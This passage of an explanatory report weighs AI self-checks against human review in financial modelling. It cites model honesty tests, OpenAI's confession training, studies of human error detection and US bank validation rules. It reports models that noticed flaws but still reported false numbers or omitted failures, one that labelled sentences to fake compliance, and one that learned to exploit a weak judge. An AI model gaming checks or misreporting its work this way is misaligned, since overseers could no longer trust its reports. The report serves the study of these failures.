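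The cases show that certain failures happen and how they happen. Measuring how often they happen requires running a fixed set of tasks and counting every outcome, including the successes.

### Developers' tests of honest reporting

Developers run such tests and choose which ones to publish. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its two system cards itself, so those results are self-reported. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says that early versions of Claude often left out important information because they had not noticed it, while more recent models increasingly notice it but still don't mention it.

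One test gives Claude a dataset with a few flawed values and either supplies a small program to analyse it or asks Claude to write one. A supplied program might, for example, replace broken measurements with 0. If three sensors read 20, 21 and 22 and a fourth is broken, this lowers the average from 21 to 15.75. Claude should notice the problem and fix it before reporting a number. In the most common failure, Claude noticed the questionable logic but reported the number anyway, much as some models recognized that an engineering problem was impossible and still marked it as solved. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that Schwartz used, was especially prone to this.

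The table shows the results for Opus 4.8 on this test and three others.

| Test | What Claude should do | Opus 4.8 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed data | Fix the problem before reporting a result | Never reported a false number | None had a perfect score |
| Summary of a coding session with failures | Mention the failures without being asked | Left them out 3.7% of the time | Mythos Preview left them out 27.6% of the time |
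| Misleading code | Trace a value through several files | No wrong answers | Opus 4.7 was wrong 25% of the time |
| Unfamiliar software command | Admit ignorance, or check a faulty example | Near-perfect | More than ten times worse (Opus 4.7) |

Anthropic calls the improvement in summaries fivefold, but the two rates, 27.6% and 3.7%, differ by a factor of about 7.5. In this test, Claude receives the record of a session that was not fully successful and has to summarize it as its own work. The request is open-ended and sometimes includes praise for doing a great job. Claude did not produce the failures itself, so the test measures whether it reports problems it can see in a record and is weaker evidence of how well it detects its own errors.

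When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic highlighted a related figure, saying the model was four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code go unnoticed. ActuIA's trade-press article *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that this figure is also self-reported.

Opus 5 also identified the problem in every case of the flawed-data test. Such perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Anthropic describes the tests in the Opus 4.8 card as simple "toy" evaluations, and they are much shorter than the long sessions in which it expects these failures most. Every dataset in the Opus 5 version of the flawed-data test contained a flaw or came with a program that mishandled it, so a model that objected to everything would also have got a perfect score for noticing problems.

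This kind of design did distort another result. One test for Opus 5 presented confusing evidence about a failing computer job, and the right response was always to take no action. Opus 4.7 scored higher than the newer Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.7's general reluctance to act, not to more thorough investigation.

Both models did less well on the impossible engineering problems. With the original answer form, Opus 4.8 failed to reject most of them, and Opus 5 was inconsistent from one run to the next. Those flaws were harder to spot than a missing value, but the results still show that a model can score perfectly on one kind of flaw and do poorly on another.

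The system cards also include evidence that weakens their best results. Anthropic lists five examples in which Opus 4.8 fell short of human researchers, and it labels two of them as cases where the model skipped an easy check. When testing Opus 5, Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. On factual questions without a search engine, Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy than Opus 4.8 but also a 6% higher rate of false answers. When an early version invented facts, its internal activity sometimes represented them as invented.

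### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report what it would otherwise leave out. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

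During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the score for the main answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a fault. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line, because the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the reward for the bad answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the first three sentences have 11, 19 and 20 words. The labels made the letter appear to meet the requirement, though the model admitted in its confession that it had not met the word counts.

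In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of answers. The share of violations that it concealed or missed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 11% if the model broke them in 40% of its answers, and 44% if it broke them in only 10%.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model as the judge for both outputs. The trained model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, which got worse while appearing to improve. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince a judge. This argument is more persuasive when a model admits a fault, which the judge can then look for, than when it reports that everything is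 fine and the judge has to check the whole answer.

OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept, tested only on a small scale, and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore mainly help with the last step of self-diagnosis, reporting a problem the model has already recognized. For example, a model that doesn't know it has made the merger mistake can report a synergy of +60 and honestly state in its confession that it did nothing wrong.

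## Human reviewers and whether self-checks can replace them

A model can't report an error it hasn't recognized, so someone else, usually a human reviewer, has to find it. How much a firm would lose by relying on the self-check alone depends mainly on how many of the model's missed errors a person would catch. Long before language models existed, researchers measured how well people find errors in spreadsheets and found that they miss many of them.

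### How many errors people find

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) summarizes several experiments. In Panko's 1999 experiment, students inspected a spreadsheet alone and then met in teams of three to combine their findings. In 1993, Galletta and colleagues had individuals look for spreadsheet errors, and in 1997 Johnson and Tjahjono ran a similar test on program code. The table shows the average share of errors found.

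| Experiment | Material | One person | Team of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko | Spreadsheet | 63% | 83% |
| Galletta and colleagues | Spreadsheet | 56% | Not tested |
| Johnson and Tjahjono | Program code | 23% | 44% |

Expertise made little difference in the 1993 experiment. Certified accountants found slightly more errors than business students, and experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones.

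Teams find more errors than individuals, but fewer than they would if each person missed errors independently. If three people each miss 37% of errors independently, all three will miss the same error only 5% of the time (0.37³), so the team should find 95%. Panko's teams found 83%, so they missed more than three times as many errors as expected. The most likely reason is that some errors are hard for everyone to find.

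Meeting as a team seems to add little. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined students' individual results into every possible group of three, without any meeting, and estimated that a group would correct 81% of the errors. It also notes that the gain in Panko's experiment came only from pooling errors that individuals had already found.

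Estimates for working conditions are lower. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) estimates from data on commercial code inspections that one person would catch 20% to 40% of errors. Inspection is tiring, and people find far fewer errors in long sessions. It is also slow. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), the students in Panko's experiment needed about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with only about 20 unique formulas. At that pace, one person would need 37.5 hours to inspect 1,000. The same paper reports that the students found a smaller share of the errors in long formulas.

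Few people who build spreadsheets inspect them this thoroughly. More often, a colleague looks over the results to see if they are reasonable. Panko considers this human sense check a good way to start, but he knows of no evidence that it substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones. He adds that the limited research suggests people are poor at recognizing even serious errors. A model's self-check may therefore be replacing a quick look that catches much less than 63% of the errors.

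### People and models on the same errors

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, and had two second-year finance students review a random sample of 100. The table compares the students' average results with those of GPT-4o, the best of the models tested.

| Kind of error | Students found | Students' precision | GPT-4o found | GPT-4o's precision |
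|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as a date of April 31 | 60.6% | 83.3% | 78.8% | 39.2% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 44.7% | 85.0% | 52.4% | 43.2% |
| Reasoning, such as two conflicting growth rates | 44.0% | 84.6% | 57.4% | 28.4% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every kind, but most of its reports were wrong. For reasoning errors, it raised about five false alarms for every two errors it found. It did especially badly on calculation errors. It found 22% of them, and only about 6% of the ones it reported were real. It found 60% of the cases where two figures in a document disagreed.

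The comparison is weak evidence about professional reviewers and current models, because He, Gu and colleagues used only two students and ran GPT-4o in May 2025. GPT-4o had also generated the planted errors, which could have made them easier for it to find. A report counted as correct only if it named the right type of error, so some of the "false alarms" may have been real errors reported as the wrong type.

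Newer models may find more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had frontier models and two commercial review tools check the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by criticizing nearly everything.

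The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. People may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only about a quarter to a third of each.

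People can also check results together with a model. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, had teams check published social science for errors. Teams without AI found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted teams, which found 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams. The published version is titled *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). The assistants date from early 2025 or before, and current ones might help more. But adding a fallible checker evidently doesn't always improve a review, perhaps because people spend time on its suggestions or look less carefully themselves.

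### How people respond to warnings

A warning helps only if it changes what the reader does. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this effect on 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. They saw an answer to each question from the language model GPT-4o mini, which was right on four and wrong on four, and could check it by searching the web or following links. One group saw only the answers, and the other three also saw how uncertain the model was, in different forms.

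| What participants saw | Effect compared with seeing only the answer |
|---|---|
| One uncertainty score for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | Less confidence in their own answers, and less checking of outside sources |
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | More agreement with the AI |

None of the three forms reliably made people's answers more accurate, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard. The effects on behaviour are still a concern, because scores meant to encourage caution led one group to check less and another to agree more.

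Highlighting single words is similar to flagging single cells in a workbook. Readers may have taken the unhighlighted words as confirmed, which would explain why they agreed more often. The experiment did not test this explanation, and its highlighting marked degrees of uncertainty rather than warning that a particular figure was wrong. It is still unclear whether people read the absence of a warning as approval.

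The wording of a warning also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model wrote "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect.

False alarms can lead readers to change something that was correct, as well as to ignore later warnings. Panko describes a 2005 experiment in which Galletta and colleagues had students write with or without a grammar checker. The students who used it made more grammatical errors because they often accepted its wrong suggestions. Similarly, if a merger really does destroy value, a false alarm about the −40 could lead an analyst to change it to a positive number.

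Grammar checkers are only loosely comparable, since a language model can explain its warning and the user can question the explanation. But an explanation can also make a false alarm more convincing. Villavicencio and colleagues note that in some earlier studies, explanations did not reduce overreliance on AI, or even increased it.

### A combined review in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a financial model contains 1,000 figures, of which 50 are wrong. This 5% error rate is at the top of the range that Panko gives for spreadsheet formulas (2% to 5%). A language model checks all the figures, catches 30 of the errors and raises 19 false alarms. Thus 30 of its 49 warnings are correct, a precision of 61%, and 20 errors remain among the 951 figures without a warning.

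A figure has a 5% chance of being wrong before the check, and a 2.1% chance (20 / 951) if the check doesn't flag it. A reader who assumes that every unflagged figure is correct will still accept all 20 remaining errors.

Now suppose a person who misses 40% of errors also reviews the figures. Working alone, this person would miss 20 errors, as many as the model. How much they gain by working together depends on whether they miss the same errors. The table assumes that someone corrects every error the model flagged.

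| How the person reviews | Figures read | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the flagged figures | 49 | 20 |
| Reads everything and misses errors independently of the model | 1,000 | 8 |
| Reads everything but misses the same errors as the model | 1,000 | 20 |
| Reads everything but, reassured by the lack of warnings, finds only 30% of the unflagged errors | 1,000 | 14 |
| Reads the flagged figures and a random half of the others | About 525 | About 14 |

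In the second row, the person finds 60% of the 20 errors that the model missed, leaving 8. In the third, the second review catches no additional errors, although it takes as much work. The same number of errors remain in the last two rows, so false reassurance can be as harmful as skipping half of the unflagged figures. A simple precaution is to have the person review the figures before seeing the model's warnings.

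True independence is unlikely, since even Panko's students missed many of the same errors. A person and a model may share fewer misses than two people do. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of research papers and found that they criticized largely different paragraphs. That could mean they catch different errors or just emphasize different things. In the example, the number of errors left is therefore most likely between 8 and 20.

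### Review when AI produces more work

The worked example assumes the person has time to read all 1,000 figures. Software firms adopted AI early, and their experience suggests reviewers may not have that time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

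The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
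| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |

This did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He, Agarwal and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The results may also carry over poorly to finance, because a faulty program often fails visibly when people use it, while a valuation that is 5% too low produces no visible failure.

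Human review also varies with the degree of automation in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% before AI agents came into use, so automation doesn't explain the whole difference.

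There is less evidence from finance, and much of it comes from vendors. *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), from the financial reporting software vendor Workiva, reports a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. Of the executives, 84% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, but 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. According to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, the confidence question was about an annual report, and 45% were very confident while 39% were somewhat confident.

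Workiva sees a disconnect between executives' beliefs and the evidence, but the two figures don't have to conflict. A company that has found one AI error among thousands of correct figures could still be fairly confident, and executives who say they trust unreviewed output may still have someone review it. In another 2026 survey, of 1,279 people with responsibility for or influence over their organization's finances, the research firm Forrester found that AI supported 63% of core finance workflows but ran only 11% with minimal human input. Unreviewed use therefore seems to be a minority practice in finance, although people who are nominally involved may not check much.

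### The dispute over replacing reviewers

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate among software developers. One side sees human review as the bottleneck that keeps firms from getting the promised productivity gains from AI. One company, StrongDM, has instructed its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The other side believes people must remain accountable and take part in every step of the review.

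The time that human review takes is a serious argument for replacing it with self-checks. In the tests by Krumdick and colleagues, agents finished a financial model more than 17 hours sooner than human experts. If a reviewer then spends 37.5 hours inspecting 1,000 formulas, the firm loses all the time it saved by using the agent. A reviewer could concentrate on the riskiest formulas, but Panko objects that a typical spreadsheet has dozens of ordinary formulas for every obviously risky one, so most of its errors are probably in the ordinary ones. A reviewer who wants to protect a decision, rather than find as many errors as possible, can start with the figures on which the decision depends. In the merger, comparing the synergy with the value of the savings takes a minute and tests the figure that matters most.

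The models that He, Gu and colleagues tested did worse on longer documents, which weakens another argument for replacing human reviewers, that a model can check every cell without getting tired. A score combining precision and sensitivity fell from 40% to 17% as document length rose from 2,500 to 50,200 words. Splitting documents into pieces, with otherwise identical prompts, lowered the average score of five smaller models from 31% to 20%, because some of the planted errors could be found only by comparing distant passages. Current models handle long documents better, but the agents in the recent workbook tests still left many errors in place.

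The best argument for keeping a human reviewer is that a model's self-check shares the assumptions behind its mistake, as in the merger example. People also check their own work in circular ways. Panko notes that they tend to test a spreadsheet with inputs likely to confirm it and often have only the spreadsheet's own results to compare it with. But a second person at least has different training and experience. So does a second AI model, to a lesser extent, so this argument counts against self-checks more than against automated review in general.

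A reviewer may also know things that aren't in the file. If a company has ten important costs and the spreadsheet includes only nine, every formula can be correct and every total can reconcile. Panko doubted that error-checking software could detect such an omission, and Litvak's results suggest that language models still have trouble with this kind of error. Someone who runs the business might notice the missing cost at once, just as Schwartz knew which physics cross-checks to ask for. A firm can reduce the problem by giving the model a list of expected costs to compare with the spreadsheet, but somebody has to know what belongs on the list. The physicians' poor results also show that expertise alone doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will notice what is missing.

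Another argument for human reviewers is accountability, which doesn't depend on who finds more errors. If the board approves a merger because of a false synergy figure, someone has to answer for it, and a firm can't discipline a language model. Supporters of automation can reply that a person's approval doesn't make a number correct. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without a comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, but if they hadn't, their approval made someone accountable without protecting against errors. Accountability improves a review only if the person responsible has enough time and knowledge to reject the work.

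### Rules on independent validation in US banking

Banks have long had formal guidance on who should check their calculations. From 2011 until April 17, 2026, the main US document was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, then replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), lists the other documents the regulators withdrew at the same time, including 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

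The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the word "model" for a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Such a model might estimate how many borrowers will default. Sound practice includes "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts. They need three things:

- the expertise to judge the model
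- enough independence to stay objective
- enough standing in the organization to get changes made

A language model that checks its own work lacks this independence and has no authority to change anything. A separate AI reviewer would be more independent, but the guidance describes effective challenge as the work of individuals, which most naturally means people.

Validation covers whether the model's design is sound, how its outputs compare with real outcomes, and whether it keeps performing as conditions change. A bank generally completes it before first using the model. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank should give more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people affected and consider restricting its use. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective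 the review is, so a separate department does not have to do it.

The guidance has large gaps for the kind of work language models do. It excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, so subtracting 650 from 770 would not count as a model. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. The AI exclusion appears to concern the AI systems themselves, so a conventional loan-loss model built by an agent would probably still be covered.

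The guidance is also not binding. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators say they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. If a bank let the agent that built its loan-loss model also validate it, the bank would fall short of effective challenge, but regulators would not criticize it for that alone.
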